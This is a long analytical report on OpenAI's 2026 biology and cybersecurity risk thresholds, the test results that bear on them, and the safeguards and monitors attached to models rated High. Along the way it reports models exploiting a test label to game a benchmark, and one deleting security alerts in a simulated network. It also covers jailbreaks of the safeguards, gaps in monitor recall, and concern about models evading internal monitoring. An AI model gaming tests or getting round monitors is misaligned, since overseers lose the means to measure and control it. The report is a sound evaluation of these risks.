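GPT-5.6 and Astra both exceeded the threshold on three of the four tests for High and on none of the tests for Critical. OpenAI concluded that it should treat them as High "precautionarily".

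ProtocolQA is the only test for High that the models still fail, but this may be less reassuring than it looks because the 54% threshold is a strong expert's score. In the ChatGPT agent card, OpenAI gave the median expert's score as 42%, so GPT-5.6 Sol, at 43.5%, does about as well on the test as a typical scientist with a doctorate. A novice with help that good might do considerably better than one without it.

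Astra's result on tacit knowledge depends heavily on how OpenAI treats refusals. Astra refused so often that it scored only 63.3%, well below the threshold, but it scored 90% when refusals were counted as successes. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) calls the adjusted figure a conservative upper bound and attributes most of the large jumps in reported scores to safety training rather than to changes in ability. Counting refusals as successes is sensible in a safety test, because a refusal doesn't show that a model lacks the knowledge, but the true score could be anywhere between the two figures.

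It's also hard to see any progress on these tests after April. GPT-5.6 did slightly worse than GPT-5.5 on tacit knowledge and TroubleshootingBench, which OpenAI thinks could be noise in tests that had become saturated (so easy for the models that scores stop rising). A saturated test can still show that a model is above a threshold, but not how far above.

### How OpenAI tests for Critical

By contrast, models do badly on the tests for Critical, but nobody knows quite where the thresholds should be. In April, OpenAI proposed 50% as the level of concern for the protein-binding test, but in July it used 30%. Over the same period, it raised the threshold for DNA design from 80% to 90%. It based the July figures on a survey of 20 independent experts and the judgment of its own specialists. Models scored too low for either change to affect a rating.

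OpenAI retired both tests in September after finding flaws in them. In the protein-binding test, some interim versions of the model had worked out that each set contained exactly one correct answer, because a label in the test's software included the phrase "single_true". The DNA test scored designs with another computer model, so a high score might only have shown that the AI had learned to copy that model's mistakes.

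OpenAI replaced them with three tests that use unpublished results from real experiments, and kept the AAV test:

| New test | Threshold | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra (best version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effects of mutations on a human protein (SHP2) | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Cell entry by bat coronaviruses | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Co-evolution of bacterial viruses and plasmids (lower is better) | 9.40 | Not given | 12.58 |

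Astra missed all of these thresholds by a wide margin. OpenAI tested both the normal model and a "helpful-only" version trained not to refuse, so refusals probably don't explain the low scores. The results are decent evidence that Astra can't yet make the kind of predictions a designer of new pathogens would want. But that evidence is limited because the tests are harmless stand-ins for the real task, and OpenAI admits that setting thresholds for the three new tests is difficult. It called its approach preliminary and drew on a survey of 14 outside experts.

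A year earlier, specialists from Signature Science, a national security and life sciences organization, had reached a similar conclusion after trying to get ChatGPT agent to help invent new threats. According to OpenAI, they found that it could summarize published work well but did not significantly help in designing threats that were new, feasible and dangerous.

All of the tests OpenAI used for Critical up to September concern design, and none directly measures the condition about automated laboratories. OpenAI began to address this gap in its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes the card's description of an exploratory evaluation by Sequitur Research, which measured how much of a simulated laboratory workflow GPT-6.2 Astra could carry out on its own. The work involved only harmless organisms. The evaluation tests the relevant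 ability, although a simulation leaves out much of what goes wrong with real equipment.

### What outside testers found

SecureBio tested two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026, the same week as Altman's interview. OpenAI reports that the later version beat every human expert's score on SecureBio's knowledge tests. Results on longer tasks that require the model to act were strong but less conclusive, partly because it refused many of them. SecureBio's main remaining concern was that the model could help expert actors with sophisticated planning.

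The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tested whether GPT-5.5 could help biology experts in scenarios relevant to national security. It found no sign of a broad increase in helpfulness over a version of GPT-5 with its refusals removed. That is mildly reassuring about the pace of progress, but OpenAI was already treating GPT-5 as High, and CAISI compared GPT-5.5 with another AI model rather than with the tools of 2021.

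SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* shows that Sol outscored every human expert on all four of SecureBio's knowledge tests, and every model SecureBio had previously tested on three of them. The largest gain was on World-Class Bio, which tests niche knowledge that only a handful of specialists have. Sol scored 68%, about nine points more than GPT-5.5. A version without refusals also set a record on a test of evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders, but the method it found was already known, and SecureBio considered it inconvenient in practice.

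SecureBio concluded that Sol meaningfully helped experts with work that has both peaceful and harmful uses, but still needed human input because its judgment was limited. OpenAI named laboratory experts with little computational experience as one group that might benefit. Those people are not novices, so neither definition covers this finding.

The later Astra models didn't clearly extend the trend. GPT-6 Astra scored a record 57.8% on SecureBio's virology test, according to OpenAI, but its 61.6% on World-Class Bio was below Sol's 67.6%. It did better on some agentic work. It and its helpful-only version were the first models SecureBio had tested that completed a protein-design task within the time and computing limits. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found mixed changes in the successor model and no distinct increase in biological capability.

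### Do high scores mean real uplift?

In all of these tests, the model gives answers and nobody does any lab work. High is defined by what a novice can achieve with the model's help, so a good score is only indirect evidence that a model has reached it. The novice would also have to notice that something had gone wrong, describe it accurately, understand the advice and carry it out by hand, repeatedly.

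The tests could exaggerate the danger because an expert has already identified the problem and written it up with the relevant details, which a novice may not be able to do. The best published illustration is in the ChatGPT agent card. OpenAI had seven experts in biosafety and biosecurity each spend three to five hours with a version that didn't refuse, and their ratings of its success on the tasks they tried averaged about 7.7 out of 10. They thought it would most help graduate students and researchers from neighboring fields, because they already had laboratory experience and judgment, and that an undergraduate with some biology would still lack practical skills. The model also gave wrong details that could set a semi-experienced person back by months and cost them thousands of dollars.

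This is only partly reassuring, because the same experts said the real threat comes from a resourceful novice who is willing to persist, and someone planning mass murder may well be persistent. Their assessment also covers a model from July 2025, and later models may make fewer of these errors, although the flat ProtocolQA scores give some reason to doubt a dramatic change.

The tests could also understate the danger. OpenAI treats all its scores as lower bounds, and troubleshooting is only part of the work. SecureBio's virologists found that ChatGPT agent could handle background reading, experimental design and practical advice in a single request, and they thought it could compress days of research into minutes. A test made up of separate questions doesn't measure most of that benefit.

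The direct way to settle the matter is a controlled study in which researchers give some novices a model and others only the internet, have both groups attempt harmless laboratory tasks that require similar skills, and compare how many succeed. OpenAI includes "previous wet-lab uplift studies" in the evidence for its ratings of GPT-5.6 and Astra, but it doesn't report their results alongside the test scores. In both cards it also wrote that more such studies "may ultimately change this conclusion", which leaves open the possibility that its models don't meet the definition of High.

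### OpenAI's case for acting before proof

OpenAI's main argument, which it made for ChatGPT agent, is that a series of small improvements could take a model past the High threshold without any single release looking like the moment of crossing. Its earlier models were already "on the cusp" of High, and each new one was only slightly better. If OpenAI waited for definitive evidence, it might notice only after it had released several dangerous models without the right protections.

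The pace of OpenAI's releases strengthens this argument. OpenAI released GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 at intervals of 8 to 11 weeks, so a study that recruits novices, trains them in safety and follows them through weeks of laboratory work would probably report on a model that OpenAI had already replaced. Written tests, unlike most laboratory studies, are quick enough to inform a release decision.

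The weakness is that a precaution can become permanent. OpenAI first applied the label without proof in July 2025, and 14 months later it was still calling Astra's rating precautionary. In that time it could have used studies of older models to check whether its written tests predict how real novices perform. If they don't, passing three of four is a poor reason to restrict legitimate researchers, and the tests are a poor way to notice when a model becomes much more dangerous. The precaution still seems right given how bad the worst outcome would be, but it gets harder to defend as a substitute for measurement the longer it lasts.

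### Which level does Altman's warning match?

Altman's remark to Axios was about terrorist groups using models to try to create novel pathogens. OpenAI had already given models a High biology rating by then, but that rating covers known threats. Novel threats fall under Critical, and none of OpenAI's published biology ratings is Critical. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI was about to release, scored far below the threshold on both design tests in its system card.

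Altman may have been speaking loosely. His remark can also be consistent with the test results, because it was about attempts, and people can make an attempt without a Critical model. At OpenAI's event that day, he predicted that someone would develop a pathogen with a model. He didn't mention novelty, and that prediction is much closer to the High threshold.

Taken literally, though, the warning about novel pathogens went beyond anything OpenAI had measured in its own models. Heidecke said in June 2025 that AI was not yet creating unknown biological threats, and the design tests from April to September 2026 don't indicate that this had changed. The evidence is considerably better for the more modest warning that AI might help people with some training reproduce known threats, although OpenAI hasn't shown that its models meet that definition either.

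## What does the cybersecurity threshold mean, and which models had reached it?

By 6 April 2026, when Altman warned about cyberattacks, OpenAI had already released two models it treated as High in cybersecurity, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Thinking. GPT-5.5 followed later that month, GPT-5.5 Instant in May and the three GPT-5.6 models in July. OpenAI didn't rate any of them Critical. The evidence for a High rating in cybersecurity got considerably stronger between February and July, while OpenAI's biology ratings stayed precautionary all year.

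### How OpenAI defines the two levels in cybersecurity

In the framework, OpenAI counts a model as High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". A bottleneck here is whatever stops attackers from carrying out more attacks than they already do, which is often a shortage of skilled people. OpenAI names two ways in which a model could remove it:

- The model automates "end-to-end cyber operations against reasonably hardened targets".
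- The model automates the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant vulnerabilities".

A model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

- Working with tools but "without human intervention", it can produce "functional zero-day exploits", from minor ones to the most severe, for a wide range of well-defended systems that society depends on.
- It can devise new strategies for attacking hardened targets and carry them out from start to finish, "given only a high level desired goal".

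An operation is end-to-end if the model handles every stage: finding a way in, moving through the network and carrying out the attacker's goal. Software has long automated some of these stages, but a person usually has to connect them and decide what to do when one fails.

A hardened target is a well-defended computer system, for example one whose owners install updates promptly, limit what each account can do and watch for intruders. For High, the target only has to be "reasonably" hardened, and OpenAI doesn't say what counts as reasonable. An ordinary company with a competent IT department might meet this lower standard, while a major web browser or a bank's payment system might meet the higher one.

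A zero-day is a software flaw unknown to the people who could fix it, so defenders have no update to install. An exploit is a method of using a flaw, and a "functional" exploit must do more than crash the program. A model that finds some zero-days can still be rated only High, because Critical requires exploits of every severity in many well-defended systems.

Under the Critical definition's wording on human guidance, a person may give the model its aim, but the model doesn't qualify if someone has to point out promising weaknesses or redirect it when it gets stuck.

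A model would reach the High threshold if it could break into a long list of ordinary companies by finding a usable flaw in each one's software, with nobody directing the individual steps, because one person could then do the work of a large team. It would be High even if the flaws were of familiar kinds, the methods were standard, and it usually failed against well-defended systems. It would become Critical if someone could give it a general aim, such as disrupting a well-defended industrial system, and it could work out a new way to do it and succeed without help.

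OpenAI associates the High level with many more of the kinds of attacks that already happen, which could upset the balance between attackers and defenders. At the Critical level, it says a single actor could cause a catastrophe by hacking military or industrial systems.

OpenAI's own computers are also potential targets. A High model that could work for long periods without direction might get around the company's monitoring, and OpenAI could then lose the ability to track every other risk. This is presumably why cybersecurity is the only category in which High requires safeguards against a misaligned model. OpenAI wrote in the system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking that it did not yet have evidence that the model had either the inclination or the autonomy to get around its monitoring.

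### The December 2025 warning

OpenAI published its main forecast about this threshold, *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance*, on 10 December 2025. The company said it was planning "as though each new model could reach 'High'". As evidence, it cited a jump in scores on capture-the-flag exercises, a kind of hacking puzzle, from 27% for GPT-5 in August to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November.

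The comparison probably overstates the pace of general progress somewhat, because GPT-5 was a general model and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was trained for software engineering. But the trend was real. In GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's system card, OpenAI rated the model below High but already expected models to cross the threshold "in the near future". It gave the model's successor, GPT-5.2-Codex, the same rating and repeated the forecast.

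Fouad Matin of OpenAI told Axios that the main reason for the warning was the models' growing ability to work for long periods. He also said that brute-force attacks that rely on this persistence are easier to defend against, and that "in any defended environment this would be caught pretty easily". This qualification matters because one of the two routes to High concerns targets with reasonable defenses.

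The December post also described High differently from the framework. It covered models that can develop working zero-day exploits against "well-defended systems", which sounds closer to Critical, or that can "meaningfully assist" with complex and stealthy intrusions, which is a lower bar than automating them. Someone who read only the post could have formed a rather different idea of what OpenAI expected its next models to do.

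### How OpenAI tests for High

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that OpenAI studied past cyber incidents involving severe harm and found that each had required three skills: discovering advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and operating consistently enough to scale up the damage or avoid detection. So OpenAI uses a separate test for each skill.

In capture-the-flag exercises, a model has to find and exploit flaws in a deliberately vulnerable program or system to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag". OpenAI uses challenges at the level of professional competitions, gives the model common security tools and counts a challenge as solved if any of 12 tries succeeds.

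CVE-Bench, a public benchmark, tests how consistently a model can exploit known vulnerabilities in real web applications. The model gets only a general description of its task and has to probe the application from outside, without seeing its source code. OpenAI's experts consider these flaws fairly straightforward. The company runs 34 of the benchmark's 40 challenges three times each and reports the average success rate, so a model has to succeed most of the time to do well.

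Cyber ranges are simulated networks that test whether a model can carry out a whole operation. The model gets an abstract goal, makes a plan and has to chain several weaknesses together to reach it. OpenAI's range had 15 scenarios in early 2026. A model passes a scenario if it succeeds at least once in 16 trials.

The scoring rule makes a big difference. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a challenge on each independent try, the chance that it fails all 12 tries is 0.9 to the power of 12, or about 28%, so it gets credit about 72% of the time. With 16 tries, it gets credit about 81% of the time. A model can therefore score very high on the range while failing most of its attempts.

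Tries at the same challenge aren't independent, because a model that misses the key step once will often miss it again. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests frontier models on expert-level tasks. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.5 solved 66.7% of these tasks on a single try and 90.5% when given five tries. If the tries had been independent and every task had the same success rate, the second figure would have been 99.6%.

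Whether it's reasonable to count the best of many tries depends on the attack. Someone looking for a flaw in a copy of a program on their own computer can fail a thousand times with little consequence. An intruder in a company's network may get caught on the first failure, so CVE-Bench's average is more informative about that kind of attack than the cyber range's pass rate.

The table shows how the models did on these tests and two outside ones. The last row gives Irregular's results on 11 long attack scenarios. Irregular is a security company that tests models for AI developers.

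| Test (by GPT version) | 5.3-Codex | 5.4 Thinking | 5.5 | 5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag | Level with GPT-5.2-Codex | Below GPT-5.5 | Saturated | 96.7% on a new, harder set |
| CVE-Bench | 90% | Below GPT-5.3-Codex | Slightly above earlier models | Slightly above earlier models |
| OpenAI's cyber range | 80% | 73.3% | 93.3% | Not reported |
| AISI's corporate network | Not completed | Not completed | 1 or 2 runs in 10 | 7 runs in 10 |
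| Irregular's long scenarios | 0 solved | 5 solved | 7 solved | 7 solved |

GPT-5.5 did so well on the old capture-the-flag set that OpenAI could learn little more from it. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI put together 63 challenges that GPT-5.3-Codex had rarely solved even with a lot of computing power. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 96.7% on them five months after GPT-5.3-Codex was released.

### The ratings from February to July 2026

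| Date (2026) | Model | Cybersecurity rating |
|---|---|---|
| February | GPT-5.3-Codex | Treated as High; the first |
| By March | GPT-5.4 Thinking | Treated as High |
| March | GPT-5.4 mini | Below High |
| April | GPT-5.5 | Treated as High, below Critical |
| May | GPT-5.5 Instant | Treated as High; the first Instant model |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | Treated as High, below Critical |

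On the day OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, Altman called it "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity", as Fortune (2026) reported. In the system card, however, OpenAI wrote that it had no definitive evidence that the model reached High but could not rule it out. The model was the first to pass OpenAI's preset score on all three tests, and OpenAI considers doing so "necessary but not sufficient" for High.

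OpenAI had kept GPT-5.3-Codex's predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, below High because it did not operate consistently enough. On CVE-Bench, the test of consistency, GPT-5.3-Codex scored only slightly higher, at 90% compared with 87%. With 34 challenges and three tries each, that is a difference of about three attempts out of 102. The improvement was larger on the cyber range, where the number of scenarios passed rose from 8 to 12 out of 15.

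GPT-5.4 Thinking did slightly worse than GPT-5.3-Codex on both of these tests, and OpenAI again wrote that it could not be certain the model had High capabilities. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.4-Thinking Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* described High as "a conservative deployment posture" that certain test scores may trigger, and reported that the model performed worse in long scenarios that required sustained, coherent reasoning.

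OpenAI was even more cautious with GPT-5.5 Instant, basing its High rating on tests at a much higher level of reasoning effort than the released product uses. Under those conditions, the model roughly matched GPT-5.4 Thinking but was clearly weaker than GPT-5.5 on long tasks. It passed 10 of the 13 cyber range scenarios in that round of tests, compared with 12 for GPT-5.5.

By July, OpenAI was writing with more confidence, stating in the GPT-5.6 card that the two smaller models, Terra and Luna, "do reach our High threshold". Even Luna beat GPT-5.4 Thinking on the new capture-the-flag set. Four months earlier, OpenAI had rated GPT-5.4 mini, its small model at the time, below High.

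In March 2026, OpenAI added a section to the GPT-5.4 card concluding that GPT-5, which it had treated as High in biology as a precaution since August 2025, had not reached that level. It cited a randomized trial in which novices attempted virology tasks in a physical laboratory. Of the participants with access to AI models, 5.2% completed the main series of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet. OpenAI kept the High rating for its later, more capable models.

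OpenAI's system cards don't describe a similar trial for cybersecurity, in which novices attack a test network with and without a model. But cyber tests are closer to the real activity than biology tests. A model that breaks into a simulated network has done the break-in itself, but after a model answers a virology question, a person still has to do the laboratory work.

### Why OpenAI placed GPT-5.5 below Critical

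OpenAI's case relies mostly on an internal test called VulnLMP, in which a model looks for unknown flaws in real, widely used and well-defended software, including web browsers. The model gets the source code, a lot of computing power and a system that lets it follow many leads in parallel for days. OpenAI treats a crash only as a lead. A finding counts as stronger evidence only if it is reproducible and a separate checking system confirms that it has a real effect on security.

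OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 kept up research campaigns for several days, found credible flaws in hardened software and in some cases gained limited control over the program, which is a building block of a working attack. It did not build a complete exploit against any of the targets. OpenAI thought the main obstacle was judgment, because the model searched widely enough but was poor at deciding which leads deserved more work and at turning a crash into something an attacker could use. People supervised and redirected these campaigns, so the partial successes don't show what the model could do without human intervention.

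This is good evidence on the first condition for Critical, because VulnLMP tests nearly the same ability that the definition describes. The evidence on the second condition, devising and executing new strategies against hardened targets, is more indirect. GPT-5.5 had passed 14 of the 15 cyber range scenarios, so the range couldn't rule out that it met this condition. OpenAI argued instead that the model fell short because it had limited success at finding and exploiting new flaws. But the framework also lists a new method of controlling compromised machines as an example of a novel operation, and a test of finding flaws provides little evidence about that.

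A model's failure on a test also doesn't prove that it can't do the task. AISI found that performance on its own cyber tests was still improving when the model reached the limit on text processed per attempt, which was 100 million tokens (word fragments) on the ranges. An attacker with more time and money might therefore achieve more with the model than the testers did.

Irregular's FrontierCyber benchmark tests whether models can find and exploit zero-days in current commercial software and hardware. The later GPT-5.6 card reports that GPT-5.5 solved 11 of 205 challenges and none of the 12 hardest, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 19 of 197, also with none at the hardest level. Sol found serious flaws in widely used systems, and GPT-5.5 had also found the most severe of them. GPT-5.5 could therefore already find some important zero-days, but with a success rate of about 5%, it was still far from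 producing exploits of every severity in many critical systems.

OpenAI's rating of GPT-5.5 therefore seems right on the published evidence. It's less clear how long anyone should have expected OpenAI's models to stay below Critical. OpenAI used almost the same argument to place GPT-5.6 Sol below Critical in July, although Sol had gained partial control through a flaw that GPT-5.5 could only use to crash the program. In August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra.

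### What outside testers found

The most striking outside result came from AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network, which has 32 steps and which AISI estimates would take an expert 20 hours. OpenAI reported in the GPT-5.5 card that the model completed it in one of 10 attempts. AISI published a figure of two in 10, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026), and OpenAI used that figure in July. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the first model to complete the simulation, had done so in three of 10 attempts.

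Ten runs are too few to rank the two models. A model with a true success rate of 20% would succeed three or more times in about a third of sets of 10 runs. But both models sometimes finished, whereas GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 never did. Anthropic had estimated that another company would need six to 18 months to release a model with abilities similar to Mythos's, but GPT-5.5 arrived much sooner.

AISI's results on shorter tasks also put the two models about level. The Decoder gives average success rates at the expert level of 71.4% for GPT-5.5 and 68.6% for Mythos Preview, which is within the margin of error, and 52.4% for GPT-5.4. (AISI's figures for GPT-5.5 on expert tasks vary between publications, from 66.7% in April to 85% in July, so comparisons are safest within one document.)

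Other testers found smaller gains. The US government's CAISI, whose specialists worked with GPT-5.5 directly, saw only a marginal increase over GPT-5.3-Codex in finding and exploiting flaws. Irregular found a clearer improvement. Its *Assessing GPT-5.5 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that GPT-5.5 solved more of the company's long scenarios than GPT-5.4 did, at a lower cost per success. According to OpenAI's summary of the work, the cost fell by a factor of 2.7. Cost matters here because the High threshold is about removing limits on scale, and an attack that is cheap to repeat is easier to scale up.

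Irregular, an outside tester, also concluded that GPT-5.5 gives significant uplift to novice and moderately skilled attackers, and that it may remove some existing bottlenecks by automating the discovery and exploitation of relevant flaws. This almost matches the second way a model can reach OpenAI's High threshold.

GPT-5.6 Sol did better still in AISI's July results, completing the 32-step attack in seven of 10 runs. AISI judged that Sol could attack small company networks with weak security once inside them. In April, it had judged that GPT-5.5's result "may indicate" this ability. Sol didn't complete the attack on a second simulated network, which was of similar overall difficulty and had some extra protections, such as antivirus software on every machine. It reached step 21 of 23 in three of 10 runs.

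### How much can tests without live defenders show?

None of these simulations had human defenders trying to stop the model. AISI said its results apply to networks with no active defenses, minimal monitoring and slow responses. OpenAI wrote that the challenges in its own range "don't yet represent a hardened target" and that a real network contains far more irrelevant material to mislead an attacker.

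This gap is serious for the first route to High, because that route requires success against reasonably hardened targets. A model that completes an attack when nobody is watching might set off alarms within minutes at a company with a good security team. Matin said in December that a defended environment would catch such attacks pretty easily. That may still have been true in July, but we can't tell from the simulations.

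One of OpenAI's scenarios includes automated defenses that temporarily lock the model out if it sets off too many alerts at once. GPT-5.4 Thinking failed this scenario. GPT-5.3-Codex found an unintended way to delete the alerts in early trials, but failed once OpenAI closed that gap. GPT-5.5 passed, but passing takes only one success in 16 trials, so the model may have been caught many times first, and a real company would probably have reacted.

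Irregular's scores for separate skills suggest that avoiding detection was the area of least progress:

| Skill tested by Irregular (by GPT version) | 5.3-Codex | 5.4 Thinking | 5.5 | 5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting flaws | 72% | 73% | 92% | 91% |
| Evading defenses | 53% | 48% | 54% | 56% |

Between February and July, the models got much better at finding and exploiting flaws but hardly any better at evading defenses. Irregular also named a remaining weakness of both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol: operational security, the care an attacker takes to stay unnoticed.

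The lack of defenders matters much less for the second route to High. An attacker can look for flaws in a copy of a program on a private computer, where no security team would notice. Tests of that ability are therefore fairly realistic, and by July they included real zero-days in commercial products. Because either route is enough, I expect most reviewers to accept that GPT-5.6 Sol was High, and probably GPT-5.5 as well, even though nobody had shown that either could beat a competent defender.

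Because the simulated networks have no defenders, a model that fails on them would very likely fail on a defended network too. Failure is therefore good evidence that a model doesn't meet the second condition for Critical, but success doesn't establish whether it does. As models pass more of the simulations, these tests become less useful for showing that a model is below Critical. OpenAI left its own cyber range out of the July card and used VulnLMP as its only test for that level.

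### What the April warning added

OpenAI forecast in December that its models would reach the High cybersecurity threshold, and Altman announced in February that they had. In his 6 April warning about cyberattacks, he said nothing new about the level they had reached. Even GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released later that month, stayed below Critical.

He did add a timetable and a sense of scale, which the ratings lack. He spoke of significant threats within a year and agreed that a "world-shaking" attack in 2026 was possible. An attack on that scale wouldn't require a Critical model, because High already covers severe harm as the framework defines it. But the rating doesn't indicate how likely such an attack is or when it might come.

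The public evidence on the day of the interview was also weaker than it soon became. OpenAI's two High ratings at that point were both precautionary, and neither model had completed AISI's simulated attack. Stronger results for GPT-5.5 came out over the following weeks, though Altman may have known some of them already, since testing had begun. Those results made his warning more credible for organizations with weak security, but they gave much less support to the claim that an attack could get past good defenses.

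## Which safeguards did OpenAI attach to models rated High?

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026 with several safeguards. It trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitored conversations automatically, and investigated suspicious accounts. These safeguards make misuse slower and riskier, but they don't rule it out. The UK's AISI found a way past the cyber safeguards in six hours, and OpenAI released the model without AISI confirming the fix.

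### One request, followed through the layers

GPT-5.5 uses the biology safeguards that OpenAI built for GPT-5 in August 2025, so the GPT-5 system card has the fullest description of them.

The first safeguard is the model's training. OpenAI trained GPT-5 to refuse all requests for help with weapons, and never to give detailed, practical help on "dual-use" topics, which have both peaceful and harmful uses. The model should decline, or explain the science in terms too general to fix the experiment.

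OpenAI uses two monitors in case the model makes a mistake. They check the user's messages, the model's use of outside tools and the final answer. The first, a fast classifier, detects whether the conversation is about biology. If it is, the second, a slower reasoning model, determines which part of OpenAI's list of biological risks the content falls under and whether the user may see it. The system blocks any content that the second monitor finds dangerous.

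OpenAI also uses automated systems and experts on biological threats to look for people who are trying to build a weapon, and it can ban their accounts. It tries to stop banned users from returning under new accounts, and in extreme cases it may notify the police. OpenAI had announced most of these measures in June 2025. *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) also said that OpenAI would withhold details that could help people get around the safeguards.

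OpenAI designed these safeguards around its expectation that an attacker would need repeated, tailored troubleshooting over weeks or months, so a single dangerous answer matters less than a steady supply of them. For example, if the monitors caught 80% of dangerous requests and each miss were independent, someone who made ten such requests would have about a one in 10 million chance of never being caught.

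The misses may not be independent, though. A jailbreak gets a model past its safeguards, and a "universal" jailbreak works on many different forbidden requests without a redesign for each. If it works on the first request, the user can expect it to work on the tenth. OpenAI therefore concentrates more on universal jailbreaks than on tricks that work only once.

### Where biology and cybersecurity differ

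In biology, OpenAI can withhold a fairly narrow body of practical knowledge, because few members of the public need help growing a pathogen. In cybersecurity, harmful knowledge is harder to separate from knowledge with legitimate uses. OpenAI pointed out in the GPT-5.3-Codex card that attackers use the same techniques as defenders, who test networks by attacking them, look for flaws and take malware apart.

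| | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden | Help with weapons, such as evading the checks on DNA orders | Harmful acts against other people's systems, such as stealing passwords |
| Withheld from the general public | Practical help with designing, modifying, growing or deploying a self-replicating agent | Since GPT-5.5, large-scale automated searches for flaws and the chaining of several exploits |
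| Open to everyone | General scientific explanations | Education, debugging and searches for flaws that a person directs |

In April, OpenAI tightened the cybersecurity safeguards in the middle row of the table. In February, any logged-in user could use GPT-5.3-Codex's riskier dual-use capabilities by default, and only frequent users of those capabilities had to verify their identity. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI limited the two capabilities listed in the table to people in its vetted-user program.

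The Cyber Frontier Risk Council, a group of outside advisers, warned OpenAI against restricting too much. It argued that a lot of research into security flaws should stay available when people work on their own systems, open-source code or lab setups, and when the result is defensive, such as a test of a software update. This distinction is sensible but probably hard for a monitor to apply, since a conversation often won't show who owns the system.

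OpenAI's penalties in cybersecurity are more gradual for the same reason. It can watch an account more closely, block more of its requests, invite the user to apply for vetted access, or remove the account's access to the strongest cyber capabilities. It reserves suspensions and bans for the more worrying cases.

### When the user is a developer's customer

On 24 April, the day after it published the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI added information about safeguards in its API, which developers use to build its models into their own products. OpenAI knows who the developer is but may not know who typed a particular request.

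OpenAI's main tool for acting against one user of a developer's product, without cutting off the whole product, is the "safety identifier", a label that the developer can attach to each end user's requests. The label is optional at first. Under the rules OpenAI set for GPT-5, it recommends the label to developers whose products produce repeated requests for harmful biological information, and it may revoke their access if they decline. OpenAI can also hold back answers to a flagged user until its monitors have cleared them, or refuse all that person's future requests. If a customer has an agreement that OpenAI won't store its data, OpenAI still screens the conversations for biological risk but doesn't keep the answers.

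For GPT-5.5, OpenAI also made arrangements with developers whose products handle a lot of cybersecurity or coding work. Either OpenAI keeps the content its classifiers flag as severe for its staff to investigate, or the developer shares information about threats. The second option looks weaker because OpenAI then depends on what the developer notices and passes on. OpenAI kept its existing rules for most API customers, who do little cyber work.

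### Protecting the weights, and use inside the company

All the monitoring happens on OpenAI's computers. A thief who copied a model's weights could run the model with no monitors and no account to ban. The framework therefore requires security controls for every High model.

OpenAI lists four kinds of control: limits on who can access the weights, hardened infrastructure, restrictions on data leaving its systems, and monitoring. Separate teams handle intrusions, outside threats and insider threats. OpenAI doesn't publish test results for these controls, and its description of them has barely changed since June 2025. The version in the GPT-5.3-Codex system card still refers to the weights "used to power ChatGPT agent", a model from the previous year. The controls may well have improved, but outsiders can't tell from the system cards.

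Models with High cyber capability must also have safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use. OpenAI narrowed this rule in February, writing in the same card that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the rule to apply only to models that can also work by themselves over long periods. It said it had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex could do this, but acknowledged that it had no robust test of that ability.

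OpenAI monitored its staff's use of coding agents only after the fact, and it conceded that this would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report on internal risks. Before releasing GPT-5.5, it replayed real internal coding sessions with the new model in a simulated environment. GPT-5.5 was slightly more misaligned than GPT-5.4 Thinking, though nearly always in minor ways. On a severity scale of 0 to 4, both models reached level 3 in 0.01% of cases and never reached level 4.

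### How much do the monitors catch?

OpenAI reports recall and precision for some of its monitors. Recall is the share of dangerous content that a monitor flags, and precision is the share of flagged content that is dangerous.

| Monitor | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, second monitor (2025) | 83.8% | 64.7% |
| Cyber, second monitor, user prompts (February 2026) | 77.8% | 37.1% |
| Cyber, second monitor, model answers (February 2026) | 88.8% | 24.1% |
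| Biology, both monitors together (July 2026) | 94.8% | Not reported |
| Cyber, both monitors together (July 2026) | 80.6% | Not reported |

The test sets differ, so the table doesn't show a trend. OpenAI gave no such figures in the GPT-5.5 card, but it wrote in July that the second monitor for GPT-5.6 performed about as well as the one for GPT-5.5. OpenAI filled these tests with difficult cases, including jailbreaks that had fooled an earlier monitor. The monitors probably catch a larger share of ordinary dangerous requests, but a capable attacker would try to produce difficult ones.

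In February, about three in four of the answers that the cybersecurity monitor flagged in the hard test set were false alarms. OpenAI named this as a remaining risk because staff searching through many false alarms may be slow to find a real attacker.

The layers do better together. In May 2026, OpenAI tested several models on difficult artificial biology requests, first without the monitors and then with them:

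| Share of hard biology requests handled safely | Model alone | With monitors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 89.4% | 97.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.3% | 94.9% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 48.1% | 92.3% |

For GPT-5.5, the monitors stopped roughly 73% of the failures that the model's training had let through. They also stopped most of GPT-5.5 Instant's failures, which occurred about half the time without them. The table also shows that GPT-5.5 did worse than its predecessor on these requests, with or without the monitors.

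### Why near perfection is hard

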